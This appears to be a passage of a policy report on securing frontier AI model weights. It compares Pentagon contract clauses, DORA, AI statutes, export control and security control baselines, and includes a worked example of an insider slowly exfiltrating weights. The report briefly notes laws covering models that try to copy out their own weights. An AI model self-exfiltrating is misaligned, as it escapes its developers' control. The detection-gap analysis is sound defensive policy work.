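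A separate Senate bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), is more specific about weights. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced it in June, and it went to the Armed Services Committee. Its definition of a "covered incident" includes the theft of model weights, credible evidence of attempted theft, and cases in which a model tries to copy its own weights out. The definition refers to the weights of "an artificial intelligence model" and isn't limited to the model the Pentagon uses, so it could include an unreleased successor. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported in mid-November that Congress had very little time left to negotiate and pass the main defense bill before control of both chambers changed.

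### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A contract clause binds only a company that agrees to it, so this approach also depends on how much each side wants the deal. The Pentagon and Anthropic tested this in 2026, though over a term that was not a security requirement.

Anthropic wanted to keep certain limits on how the government could use its models, and the company and the government fell out publicly in February. On 3 March Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk under two statutes, which allowed the department to bar contractors from using Anthropic's products in Pentagon work. Anthropic sued in two courts.

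On 27 August, a federal district court in California ruled for Anthropic and issued a permanent injunction. It found that the Pentagon had misused a statute about the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, and that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation by two votes to one under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains, and the majority held that the person need not have hostile intent.

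The majority accepted the Pentagon's worry that a model might refuse to cooperate during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic resolved the refusals and has asked the full court to rehear the case.

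Each side was willing to lose the other's business over a term it cared about. But the separation was slower than the emergency language suggested. The government kept using Anthropic's ClaudeGov model after the designation, and the Pentagon's deadline for ending its work with the company was 30 September, almost seven months later. The department depended on Anthropic enough to need a transition, which weakens any threat to cut off a lab immediately for poor security.

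Security terms might cause less trouble than limits on use. A lab already wants to protect its weights from theft, so it would mostly disagree with the Pentagon about cost and inspection. The ruling might help the Pentagon enforce such terms. If FASCSA covers suppliers that have no bad intent, it could plausibly cover a lab whose defenses are so weak that a foreign agency could tamper with the model. Simple theft fits the statute less well, because a stolen copy doesn't alter the one the Pentagon uses.

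Excluding a lab from defense contracts is a poor remedy for insecure weights, because the lab still has the model. Its duty under the 7021 clause to maintain a CMMC status ends with the contract, so the Pentagon could no longer use the contract to require the lab to protect the weights. Exclusion works better for a machine shop, which stops receiving defense drawings when it loses its defense contracts, so the risk of a leak falls.

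### What the Pentagon's money can buy

The first large agreements with the labs were small relative to the companies. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. OpenAI had said that June that its annualized revenue had reached $10 billion, so spending the full $200 million in a single year would have increased that revenue by 2%. According to its announcement, the Pentagon initially committed only about $2 million to OpenAI.

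OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements with the Pentagon were "other transactions" for prototypes, a type of deal that Congress created so that the Pentagon could work with companies that avoid ordinary defense contracting. The standard DFARS clauses do not apply to these deals automatically, so clause 7012 binds a lab only if the parties write it in. Amending the DFARS alone could therefore miss the labs' agreements, which is probably why section 1513 refers to any "contract or other agreement" and lets the Pentagon amend the DFARS "or take other similar action".

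Whether a lab accepts a security clause depends on how the extra cost of complying compares with its profit from the deal. An agreement might pay $200 million a year and leave the lab $40 million in profit. The lab could easily accept a clause that requires it to protect only the servers holding government data, at $10 million a year. If the clause covers every copy of the weights and complying costs $300 million a year, the lab does better to decline. But if the lab already planned to spend $280 million of that on security, the clause adds only $20 million, and the lab should sign. Contracts of this size can therefore get a lab to do somewhat more than it already plans to, but they can't pay for going from SL3 to defenses against a foreign state unless the Pentagon raises the price to cover it.

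The government could gain more influence by owning the hardware that labs use. The administration has asked Congress for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. If Congress provides the money and labs want to run or train models on that hardware, the Pentagon could set security rules for the building, staff and network, but the rules would apply only to the copies of the models kept there.

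## Imposing security duties by statute

A lab can avoid a contract clause by turning down the contract, but it must comply with a statute if it wants to do business where the statute applies. DORA is a useful example because it also had to cover suppliers outside the regulated industry, in this case finance. It requires financial firms to write security terms into their contracts with technology suppliers, and EU authorities oversee the most important suppliers directly.

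### Terms that banks must demand

Article 30 of *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), DORA's official text, requires every financial firm's contracts for technology services to specify where the supplier will process and store data and how it will keep the data confidential. The supplier must also agree to help after an incident, free or at a price fixed beforehand, and to cooperate with the firm's supervisors. If the service supports a critical or important function, the supplier must test its contingency plans, take part in the firm's penetration tests, and give the firm and its supervisor "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". The two sides can agree on another form of assurance if an audit would affect the supplier's other customers.

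The financial firm remains fully responsible for complying with DORA. As with FedRAMP, the legal duty falls on the buyer and reaches the supplier through the contract, but most buyers covered by DORA are private companies.

Each firm must also keep a register of all its technology contracts, marking those that support critical functions, and show it to supervisors on request. Mondaq's *Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* (2026) reports that compiling the registers made firms map their dependencies and renegotiate inadequate contracts. A law on model weights could similarly require each lab to register every organization and site that holds a copy. In the earlier scoping example, the regulator would then know about the cloud partner's two sites and the evaluator's copy before anything went wrong.

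On 31 July 2026, the three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities, issued a statement on the risks from frontier AI models. According to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* (2026), the statement creates no new legal duties for AI companies, but they should expect their financial customers to examine their security, governance and subcontracting more closely. Those customers have little reason to ask how well a lab protects its model weights from a foreign state, because a bank loses nothing directly if an intelligence agency copies the weights and the service keeps running.

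### How a supplier becomes critical

Under Article 31, the three authorities jointly decide which suppliers are critical, using four criteria:

- how badly a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services, given the number and total assets of the firms it serves
- how important those firms are, including how many systemically important banks are among them
- how far the firms rely on the supplier for critical or important functions, directly or through subcontractors
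- how hard the supplier would be to replace

The authorities could not designate any provider until the European Commission had specified these criteria, which it did in its *Commission Delegated Regulation* of 22 February 2024. Under its recitals, reproduced by Springlex (2024), replaceability depends on the number of competitors, the alternatives for the same service and the cost of moving data and workloads elsewhere. The criterion on reliance could matter a great deal for AI labs, because a bank may use a lab's model only through a cloud platform or another company's software.

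ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes the first round of designations. The authorities collected the registers from financial firms, assessed the suppliers together with national supervisors, and notified those that appeared critical. A notified supplier has six weeks to respond with a reasoned statement, and the authorities can then ask for more information. Once they confirm the designation, oversight must begin within a month.

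Each critical supplier's Lead Overseer is whichever of the three authorities covers the sector with the most assets among the supplier's customers. If a lab served banks with €8 trillion in assets, insurers with €3 trillion and investment funds with €1 trillion, the banking authority would lead, even if most of the lab's customers were funds. A supplier from outside the EU must set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of designation, or financial firms must stop using it.

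None of the criteria concerns what a thief could do with the supplier's property. They would exclude a lab with a dangerous model and three small European customers, but would probably cover a company whose mediocre model ran inside every large bank's payment software. The procedure would suit a law on weights quite well, but labs would have to qualify based on their models' capability.

### What the overseers can do

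The Lead Overseer can demand contracts, audit reports and incident reports from a critical supplier. It can also examine and copy records, summon the supplier's representatives for explanations, and enter business premises and seal them for as long as an inspection requires. A joint examination team with staff from the EU authorities and national supervisors assists it. The supplier pays for this oversight through fees proportionate to its turnover.

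The overseer has much less power over the supplier's actual security. It can recommend better encryption or faster patching, or advise against a risky subcontractor. The supplier then has 60 days to say it will comply or explain why it won't. DORA's periodic penalty payments apply to a supplier that withholds information, resists an inspection or fails to report on what it has done, but not to one that openly rejects the advice.

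Under DORA, the overseer can publicly name a supplier that gives an inadequate explanation for not following a recommendation. National supervisors then warn the financial firms that use the supplier and, as a last resort, can order those firms to suspend the service or end their contracts. This is a sensible way to protect banks, but for model weights it has the same defect as excluding a lab from defense contracts, because the lab loses customers but still has the badly protected model. A statute on weights would need a power that DORA's overseers lack, such as ordering a lab to take an insecure server offline.

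Inspections are also limited to systems that provide or contribute to services for financial firms. These include the servers a lab uses to run its model for European banks and the copy of the weights stored there, but probably not the research cluster that holds an unreleased successor.

Inspection is harder still outside the EU, where Article 36 requires the supplier's consent and the host country's authorities must have raised no objection. Mondaq's *ESAs And UK Regulators Sign Memorandum Of Understanding On Cross Border Oversight* reports that, under an agreement with UK regulators that is not legally binding, the EU side will normally give three to six weeks' notice of an inspection. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, reported doubts about how much control EU regulators would have over cloud providers, even though the list includes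 some EU subsidiaries. An American lab that stores its weights in the United States could refuse a visit. The overseer would then have to work from documents and account for the missing inspection in its recommendations. With American labs, the US government would face this problem only at their data centers abroad.

### The list and the first year of oversight

The list the authorities published on 18 November 2025 includes cloud, data center and network providers and suppliers of specialized financial technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025). PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* (2025) names Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom among the listed providers.

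The list includes Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company that only develops AI. All three host AI models for customers, and Google also trains frontier models. DORA therefore already covers some of the companies that store model weights, though for reasons unrelated to theft.

The specialist AI companies that officials expect to designate may not object to designation. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, told Reuters that they were interested in joining, according to CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*. DORA lets a supplier apply for designation and sets a six-month deadline for the decision. A lab might find one overseer easier to deal with than audits by hundreds of banks, and might hope that official oversight would reassure customers.

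Outsiders cannot easily tell what the oversight achieved in 2026. Mondaq's review of DORA reports that the joint examination teams have been deployed, but the regulation requires publicity mainly when a supplier refuses to cooperate or gives a poor explanation, so routine findings stay private. CNA mentions a Google Cloud outage of several hours in October and a 24-hour Microsoft outage in November. Two outages are weak evidence about a scheme in its first year, and DORA's drafters did not expect it to prevent every failure.

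According to Mondaq, about 51% of the major incidents that financial firms reported for 2025 were system failures and about 10% were cybersecurity incidents. These figures suggest that officials trying to keep European finance running will spend most of their time on outages. A regulator responsible for preventing the theft of model weights would need different staff and priorities.

### What AI laws require for weights

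The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general security duty. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes such risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations, but it doesn't specify what level of protection is "adequate". Article 55 doesn't mention weights, but recital 115, which helps explain it, refers to model theft and suggests securing the weights, algorithms, servers and data sets.

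The voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025, which developers can use to show compliance, gives more detail. Signatories set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to withstand, which must include insiders, non-state outsiders and any others they expect. The Code also calls for an internal registry of the devices and locations that store a model's weights, like the register suggested above, and for protection against models that try to copy themselves out. Protection continues until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anybody can download.

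That defines the asset well, but it sets a fairly low minimum for the attackers a signatory must defend against. A signatory has to plan for foreign intelligence agencies only if it expects them to attack. Any frontier lab ought to expect this, but the wording lets the lab decide what that implies. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025. The Act still binds Meta, but a regulator would have to argue about what "adequate" means without the Code's detail.

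California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. A large frontier developer is one with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The requirement covers the unreleased successor model, which Pentagon contracts don't cover. However, the law doesn't set a minimum standard, so a lab could comply by publishing a modest plan and following it.

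SB 53's reporting rule has a larger gap. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but the category for unauthorized access to weights, or their theft, covers only cases that result in death or bodily injury. If a foreign agency copied a model and quietly used it for research, the lab might discover the theft and have nothing to report under that category. The Pentagon's 7012 clause requires a report within 72 hours of discovery, whether or not anyone has been hurt, which is clearly the better rule for weights. The EU Code is closer to the Pentagon's approach. It gives signatories five days to make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach and expressly includes the theft of weights.

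New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators revised it after the governor signed it in December 2025. It now follows California's model of a published framework and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. Audits could expose a lab that fails to do what it promised, but if auditors check the lab only against its own framework, a lab that faithfully follows a weak plan will pass.

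Developers in these states therefore have to explain their security and, broadly, do what they said, but nobody has told them how strong that security must be. The requirement still has some value because a published plan gives regulators, customers and the lab's own employees a standard to hold the lab to.

### Federal bills and the White House Accord

Congress has not imposed a general duty to protect model weights. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing program for advanced AI at the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part before deploying a model and supply material on request, which could include the model's weights. A program that collected weights from every leading lab would be a very attractive target. Its staff could avoid collecting them by testing models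 on the labs' premises.

Senator Gillibrand's bill, discussed in the previous section, would treat the theft of model weights as a military incident. Both bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

The administration has preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable.

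The outside auditor could be the useful part of the accord if companies let the auditor examine weight security and publish something about the results. The accord also shows that six large companies will accept outside scrutiny in principle. But a company that found the accord inconvenient could withdraw and face only embarrassment, so the accord is weaker than even a purchase contract, which lets the buyer stop paying.

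### Export control as a middle way

Export law gets its authority from legislation and doesn't depend on the government buying anything, but officials can attach conditions to individual licences, much as a buyer can to a contract. If model weights were on the list of controlled technology, a lab would need a licence to send a copy to a data center abroad. The licensing authority could grant it on condition that the data center met a security standard.

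The United States tried to impose security duties in January 2025, when the Commerce Department issued the AI diffusion rule in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule put the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations on the export control list. Its separate scheme for approving data centers abroad drew on FedRAMP's High baseline, which would have made a standard written for federal cloud services a condition for receiving advanced AI chips. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it.

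The EU updates its own export control list every year. The version that took effect on 20 November 2026 mainly adds data center chips and semiconductor manufacturing equipment, according to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). The Commission can amend the list without a new law, although Parliament and the Council each have two months to object. Changes must reflect international commitments that the member states have accepted. Because the main export-control groups work by consensus, one country can block a new entry, and the Commission has cited reports that Russia did so for emerging technologies. Since 2025 the EU has used a separate series of entries to get around this. Model weights could go into that series if the member states agreed to control them.

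Even a working export control rule would not cover the most important case, the theft of weights held in a lab's home country. A lab that kept all its weights there would need no export licence, and spies would ignore the licence requirement. Legislators could instead require a licence to possess the weights. The United States does something similar for certain dangerous pathogens, whose holders must register and meet security requirements. None of the AI laws described above goes that far. Export control is better suited to the narrower problem of overseas copies, and would give labs a reason to keep fewer of them.

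### Choosing between contract and statute

The table compares purchase contracts with statutes as ways to make a lab protect its weights, using examples from CMMC and DORA.

| | Contract | Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Companies that sell to the government, and suppliers they bind in turn | Every company that meets the legal definition |
| Speed | CMMC: unveiled in 2019, first version in early 2020, in contracts from November 2025 | DORA: proposed in September 2020, first designations in November 2025 |
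| Durability | The buyer can stop asking | Legislators must change the law, but officials may enforce it weakly |
| Remedy | No contract, or liability for false statements | Whatever powers the law gives, potentially including orders to fix a fault |
| Leaving | Decline or end the contract | Leave the market or, for a home-country law, move the company |

Both contract-based schemes took more than five years, although speed is supposed to be the great advantage of using contracts. The Pentagon needed formal rules for CMMC and then redesigned the program after its suppliers complained. A government in a hurry could still negotiate terms with a few labs in weeks if the labs agreed.

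The difference in durability is easier to see. On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon issued two memoranda that put all future CMMC milestones "in abeyance until further notice", as National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026) reports. Contracting officers had to remove outside assessments from open solicitations, and from existing contracts before the next option period or at the next routine modification. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports that a further memo of 3 September made this a binding purchasing instruction. Nobody had to repeal the published CMMC rule, because the Pentagon, as the customer, could stop asking for the certificates.

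No EU official could cancel DORA's audit rights or designation procedure in that way. The Commission would have to propose an amendment, and Parliament and the Council would have to adopt it. Until then, the contract terms DORA requires of banks would stay mandatory, even if the Commission and every supervisor opposed them.

A statutory basis doesn't always make a duty durable. The AI diffusion rule rested on an export-control statute, but a new administration still abandoned it by announcement because the duty itself was in an agency rule. Legislators can also change the statute itself, as New York's did when they rewrote the RAISE Act before it took effect. By contrast, the older contract clause, 7012, survived the CMMC suspension. A duty lasts if it is hard to change, and writing it into the text of a law is one fairly reliable way to make it so.

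Supporters of contracts can answer that the Pentagon's ability to pause CMMC was useful. CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* describes small suppliers that were reconsidering defense work because of compliance costs and long waits for audits. If their complaints were justified, a statute would have kept a mistaken requirement in force for longer. Mondaq's *DoW Review Pauses Parts Of The CMMC Program* (2026) notes that the program has paused several times and that each pause led to changes in the standard. But the companies that had already prepared had spent money on a requirement their competitors could now ignore.

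The strongest argument for a statute is that it can cover a lab that refuses all military work and a model that no one has bought yet. A contract corrects the mismatch between the labs' incentives and the public's, described at the start of this report, only for labs that want the business and only for the systems the contract covers. A statute also keeps a careful lab from losing ground to a rival that saves money by neglecting security.

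Critics worry that such a law would entrench the largest companies. Protecting weights costs a lot before a lab has sold anything, and the cost isn't proportionally lower for labs with less revenue. If it came to $300 million a year, a lab with $30 billion in revenue would spend 1% of it on compliance, while a lab with $1 billion would spend 30%. DORA's fees scale with turnover, but they cover only the overseers' costs, not what companies spend on security. AI companies have shown interest in joining DORA, which may be because they see oversight as an advantage over smaller rivals, although they may just want to sell to banks.

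California's revenue threshold exempts smaller developers from the framework duty. This is risky for model weights, because a model stolen from a small lab is as useful to the thief as an equally capable one stolen from a large lab. A threshold based on capability would be safer, and the government could subsidize secure computing facilities for smaller labs that cross it. Taxpayers would then bear part of the cost, which seems reasonable if the purpose is national security.

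A statute could also write bad technical rules into law. RAND's experts disagreed about what would stop a top-priority state operation, so a legislature that fixed a list of controls for SL5 would be taking a side in an unsettled dispute. DORA leaves much of its detail to technical standards, which the supervisory authorities draft and the Commission adopts. EU export law similarly puts the duty in the law itself and the list in an annex that changes every year.

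If a statute lets an agency update security controls quickly, the agency may also be able to suspend them quickly. Legislators could limit this risk by putting the duty to protect model weights, the inspection powers and the reporting deadline in the statute, and by requiring that some set of controls always be in force. The agency could then replace a control that no longer made sense, but it couldn't leave the labs without any.

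## Writing the list of required controls

A lab's engineers can do little with a legal duty to protect model weights until somebody lists what it requires. Security specialists call each item on the list a control, such as "keep a log of every login". The quickest way to produce a list is to copy one, and CMMC, FedRAMP and DORA contain hundreds of controls between them. Their drafters had other assets in mind, so a regulator needs to check which controls would make a very large file of model weights harder to steal.

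### CMMC's three levels

The 15 requirements of CMMC's Level 1 come from a clause that appears in most federal contracts. A company must limit its systems to authorized users, verify who is logging in, escort visitors, wipe drives before discarding them, fix known flaws promptly and scan for malicious software. None of the 15 requires it to log what users do on its systems, so an investigator would have little evidence to work from after a theft.

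CMMC Level 2's requirements are identical to the 110 in NIST SP 800-171 Revision 2, according to the copy of the CMMC rule on CustomsMobile. They fall into 14 families. CyberSheath's *CMMC 2.0 maturity levels are tied directly to NIST 800-171-mandated controls* lists 22 requirements on access control, 16 on protecting systems and communications, six on physical protection and two on personnel. NIST wrote the standard to keep information confidential and left out most controls on keeping services running. That focus suits the protection of model weights quite well.

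A companion guide breaks the 110 requirements into 320 objectives, which the assessor checks separately. The first requirement, for example, limits access to authorized users, processes acting on their behalf, and authorized devices. It has six objectives because the assessor checks, for each of these three groups, whether the company has identified its members and whether it limits access to them. The phrase about processes is useful for AI labs because it plainly applies to an AI agent working under an engineer's account.

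Level 3 is for companies whose data would attract skilled attackers with the resources to stay inside a network for months. According to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, a company must first have a final Level 2 certification with every requirement met. It must then meet 24 more requirements, which the Pentagon chose from NIST SP 800-172. These are the same for every company at this level, according to FutureFeed's *NIST 800-172 and CMMC Level 3*. They include a security operations center that runs around the clock, yearly penetration tests, active searches for intruders, and physical or logical isolation of systems.

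The Pentagon left dual authorization, the first requirement in SP 800-172, out of CMMC. This control requires two people to approve a sensitive operation before the system carries it out. It may be excessive for a parts manufacturer with 20 employees, but it's one of the most useful controls in the document for a lab worried about a single dishonest researcher.

### FedRAMP's baselines

FedRAMP's Rev5 baselines come from NIST SP 800-53, a catalog of more than 1,000 controls from which each program selects its own set. FedRAMP's *Rev 5 Transition Overview Presentation* gives 156 controls for Low, 323 for Moderate and 410 for High. In the 2026 rules, Low, Moderate and High became Classes B, C and D, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), and a new Class A serves providers that plan to seek a higher class later. The counts are a poor basis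 for comparing FedRAMP with CMMC, because one CMMC requirement often combines what SP 800-53 splits into several controls.

The 87 controls that separate High from Moderate include the ones that matter most for model weights. FedRAMP's *System and Communications Protection (SC)* lists SC-7(10) and SC-7(21) only in Class D. SC-7(10) requires a provider to prevent the exfiltration (unauthorized removal) of information and to test whether it can do so. SC-7(21) isolates chosen parts of a system from the rest. Moderate has a weaker related control, SI-4(18). Its text, in myctrl.tools' *SI-4(18) Analyze Traffic And Covert Exfiltration*, requires the provider to analyze outbound traffic to detect covert exfiltration, but not to block it.

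Many SP 800-53 controls contain blanks. SC-7(10), for example, does not specify how often the provider must run exfiltration tests. FedRAMP used to fill in many of these blanks, but it is removing the vast majority of its assigned values from all the Rev5 baselines under the 2026 rules. A lab could therefore set the interval at three years and still comply with the text. An agency that objected to that interval would have to say so when deciding whether to use the service.

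The baselines also omit the whole family of controls on managing a security program, which FedRAMP treats as the agencies' responsibility, according to its *Rev 5 Baselines Have Been Approved and Released* (2023). One of these controls, PM-12, requires an insider threat program. An agency's program covers its own employees, so it would miss a disgruntled engineer at the lab.

### DORA's continuity duties

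DORA gives financial firms broad duties rather than a numbered list of controls, and technical standards from the European Commission fill in the detail. A firm's management must approve and oversee a framework for managing technology risk. The firm has to keep an inventory of its systems, restrict physical and digital access, detect unusual activity, and build its network so that it can cut off an infected part instantly. It must report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it, while the Pentagon allows 72 hours.

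DORA differs from the American lists mainly in its requirements for recovery. A firm must have a continuity policy, test its plans at least once a year, keep backups on separate systems, and set targets for how quickly it will restore each function. At least every three years, larger firms must also commission a penetration test of their live systems that imitates real attackers.

Some of these duties would make theft easier if a regulator copied them into a rule on weights. Every backup of a model is another copy that somebody could steal. FedRAMP High has a similar problem, since SC-12(1) requires the provider to keep information available even if users lose their encryption keys, but RAND recommends that a lab at SL5 have no alternative way to recover a lost key. A lab probably couldn't do both for the same file. Losing a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train would hurt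 the lab but wouldn't make the public less safe, so a rule written for national security should follow RAND's recommendation.

### What RAND's levels add

RAND's benchmarks already include the American requirements. SL3 includes the measures in SP 800-171 and, in future, those of CMMC Level 3. SL4 includes compliance with FedRAMP High. But each of these is only one of dozens of entries, and a lab must also meet everything in the levels below. A lab that held both CMMC Level 3 and FedRAMP High certification would still lack the measures RAND wrote specifically for model weights.

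The most important SL3 control is a hardened interface. Authorized staff work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. A researcher can run the model or train it further but cannot open the weight file. RAND also recommends giving few people access, though its experts disagreed about how few. Some insisted that weights couldn't be secure unless access was cut to the low tens of people, and others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

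SL4 adds a hardware-enforced limit on how fast data can leave the area where the weights are stored. At 32 kilobytes a second, copying out the one-terabyte model from the first section would take about a year, even if the thief controlled every computer inside. Compressing the model to half its size first would cut that to about six months.

A research group could work behind such a limit if most of its data stayed inside, but a public service would find it harder. Suppose a site sends customers a million tokens (short pieces of text) per second, at about four bytes each. A thief who could fill that four-megabyte-per-second connection with pieces of the model would have all of it in three days. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure, perhaps partly because they had different sites in mind. Some called it incredibly useful and cheap, while others thought it both ineffective and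 very disruptive.

SL4 also calls for confidential computing, in which the chip keeps the weights encrypted in memory and decrypts them only inside a protected area that even the machine's administrator can't read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed this was the right next step, although it wasn't ready for production in mid-2024. By March 2026 it had advanced, but not far enough for SL5. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the host computer's processor for part of the protection, and that the makers' guarantees exclude physical attacks. They add that labs must press for changes while a chip is still being designed, because hardware features take years to develop.

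At SL5, the weights are kept on a network with no connection to the outside world, except for copies in production use. RAND thought labs would need new research before they could serve customers at this level. Physical protection also gets stricter. SL3 requires routine searches for hidden devices, SL4 bans devices near the weights, and SL5 requires supervision of everyone who enters.

The table compares these needs with four baselines. The entries are judgments about what each text requires, and a lab could do more.

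| Need, and RAND level where it first appears | CMMC Level 2 | CMMC Level 3 | FedRAMP High | DORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access only through an interface that resists copying (SL3) | Partly: minimum necessary access | Partly: also company-controlled devices | Partly: minimum necessary access | Partly: restricted access |
| Approval by a second person (SL3) | Omits | Omits | Omits | Omits |
| Automatic detection of unusual access (SL3) | Partly: logs and monitoring | Covers | Covers | Covers |
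| Limit on how fast data can leave (SL4) | Omits | Omits | Partly: must prevent exfiltration, by any method | Partly: measures against data leakage |
| Practice attempts to steal the weights (SL4) | Omits | Partly: general penetration tests | Covers, if the weights are in the tested system | Partly: general penetration tests |
| Weights encrypted during use (SL4) | Omits | Omits | Omits | Partly: encryption in use where necessary, or processing in a separate, protected environment |
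| Fully isolated network (SL5) | Omits | Partly: some isolation | Partly: some isolation | Omits |
| Physical protection (some at every level) | Partly: locks, escorts and visitor logs | Partly | Partly: also alarms and surveillance | Partly: restricted access |

FedRAMP High scores best, but a lab that wants to sell to an ordinary government customer usually needs only Moderate. With Moderate, it would lose the partial credit for preventing exfiltration and the full credit for practice thefts.

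### An employee who copies slowly

An example of a theft can show how the controls would work together, which counting gaps in a table doesn't. In this example, a researcher works at a lab that stores its one-terabyte model on a training cluster. His job requires him to load the weights, so he has permission to read them. He cuts the file into pieces and disguises them as experiment results. He then uploads about 17 gigabytes a day to a private account with the same cloud storage company the lab uses, and has the whole model after 60 days.

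| Baseline | What might stop him | What would only record or detect it | What no requirement provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMMC Level 1 | General control of outside connections | General monitoring of outside connections | A log of what he read |
| CMMC Level 2 | Blocking all network traffic the lab hasn't approved | Logs that identify him; monitoring of outbound traffic | Any barrier to copying by an authorized user |
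| CMMC Level 3 | Controlled transfers, if the weights have a security zone of their own | Round-the-clock monitoring; searches for intruders | A second person's approval |
| FedRAMP Moderate | Blocking all network traffic the lab hasn't approved | Analysis of traffic for covert exfiltration | A duty to prevent exfiltration |
| FedRAMP High | The duty to prevent exfiltration; isolation of the weights | Closer monitoring of privileged users | A maximum speed; a second person's approval |
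| DORA | Measures against data leakage, of the firm's choosing | Detection of unusual activity; the incident report | A maximum speed; a second person's approval |

At Level 2, the rule on unapproved traffic would stop him from using an obscure file-sharing site. But if he uses his own account with the storage company the lab has approved, a simple filter that checks only the destination's address can't distinguish his account from the lab's. The lab would need a filter that can. An assessor could pass the lab without asking about that, because the requirement is to deny traffic by default and the lab does so.

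The logs would record every upload, but somebody would have to notice the suspicious one. Researchers move large files all day, and a colleague may send more than 17 gigabytes for a legitimate reason. The logs would be most useful for finding out who took the model, after it was too late to get it back.

FedRAMP High is the only American baseline with a requirement aimed directly at the researcher's plan, but it could still fail to stop it. The lab could pass its exfiltration test because an alarm goes off when testers try to send 500 gigabytes in an hour, even though nobody has tried 200 kilobytes a second, which is roughly the researcher's average speed. And if the lab had put only its government service inside the FedRAMP boundary, none of the 410 controls would apply to the cluster.

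RAND's measures work earlier. With SL3's hardened interface, the researcher could run his experiments but couldn't read the file, so he would have nothing to cut up. If he found a flaw in the interface, SL4's limit of 32 kilobytes a second would stretch his 60 days to a year, giving the lab longer to notice him. Dual authorization would force him to recruit or deceive a colleague. A regulator who could add only one control to CMMC Level 2 should probably choose the hardened interface, because it also works against an outsider who steals the researcher's password and an AI agent that uses his account.

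### Lists written for AI

Several bodies have tried to write controls for AI systems, with quite different readers in mind.

The EU Code of Practice of July 2025 has the most usable list of controls in force. Its signatories agree to encrypt unreleased weights in storage and in transit, decrypt them only into temporary memory for legitimate use, and adopt confidential computing where appropriate. They also agree to harden the interfaces to the weights (the Code suggests limiting output speed) and to review at least every six months who and what has access. These measures cover much of what the table shows is missing from CMMC. Signatories may substitute other measures that meet the same objective, and the phrase "where appropriate" gives them some room to postpone the more expensive requirements.

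In the United States, NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 that proposed five control overlays for AI systems, four for organizations that use or adapt AI and one for AI developers. An overlay takes controls from SP 800-53 and adds instructions for a particular use. A concept paper sets out a plan and invites comments, so it gave labs nothing to comply with. The second draft of NIST's guidance on the misuse of powerful models, published in January 2025, includes an objective on preventing model theft, but the guidance is also voluntary. In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that works with AI companies, began collecting practices for securing AI agents by asking the public for information, which may improve a future list of controls.

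The National Security Agency and its partners in four allied countries published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* in April 2024. It advises organizations to harden the interfaces to model weights, aggressively isolate weight storage and switch off unneeded hardware communication. RAND gave similar advice that spring. The guidance is not binding, and it was written for organizations that run AI systems developed by others. The later guidance that Congress ordered from the agency's AI Security Center would address how labs secure the systems they develop themselves.

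AI companies also have a list, published through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. The Forum's July 2024 brief on foundational security practices describes a starting point that its members could broadly accept. It is therefore a reasonable guide to which controls labs won't oppose, but a poor basis for deciding what would stop a foreign intelligence agency.

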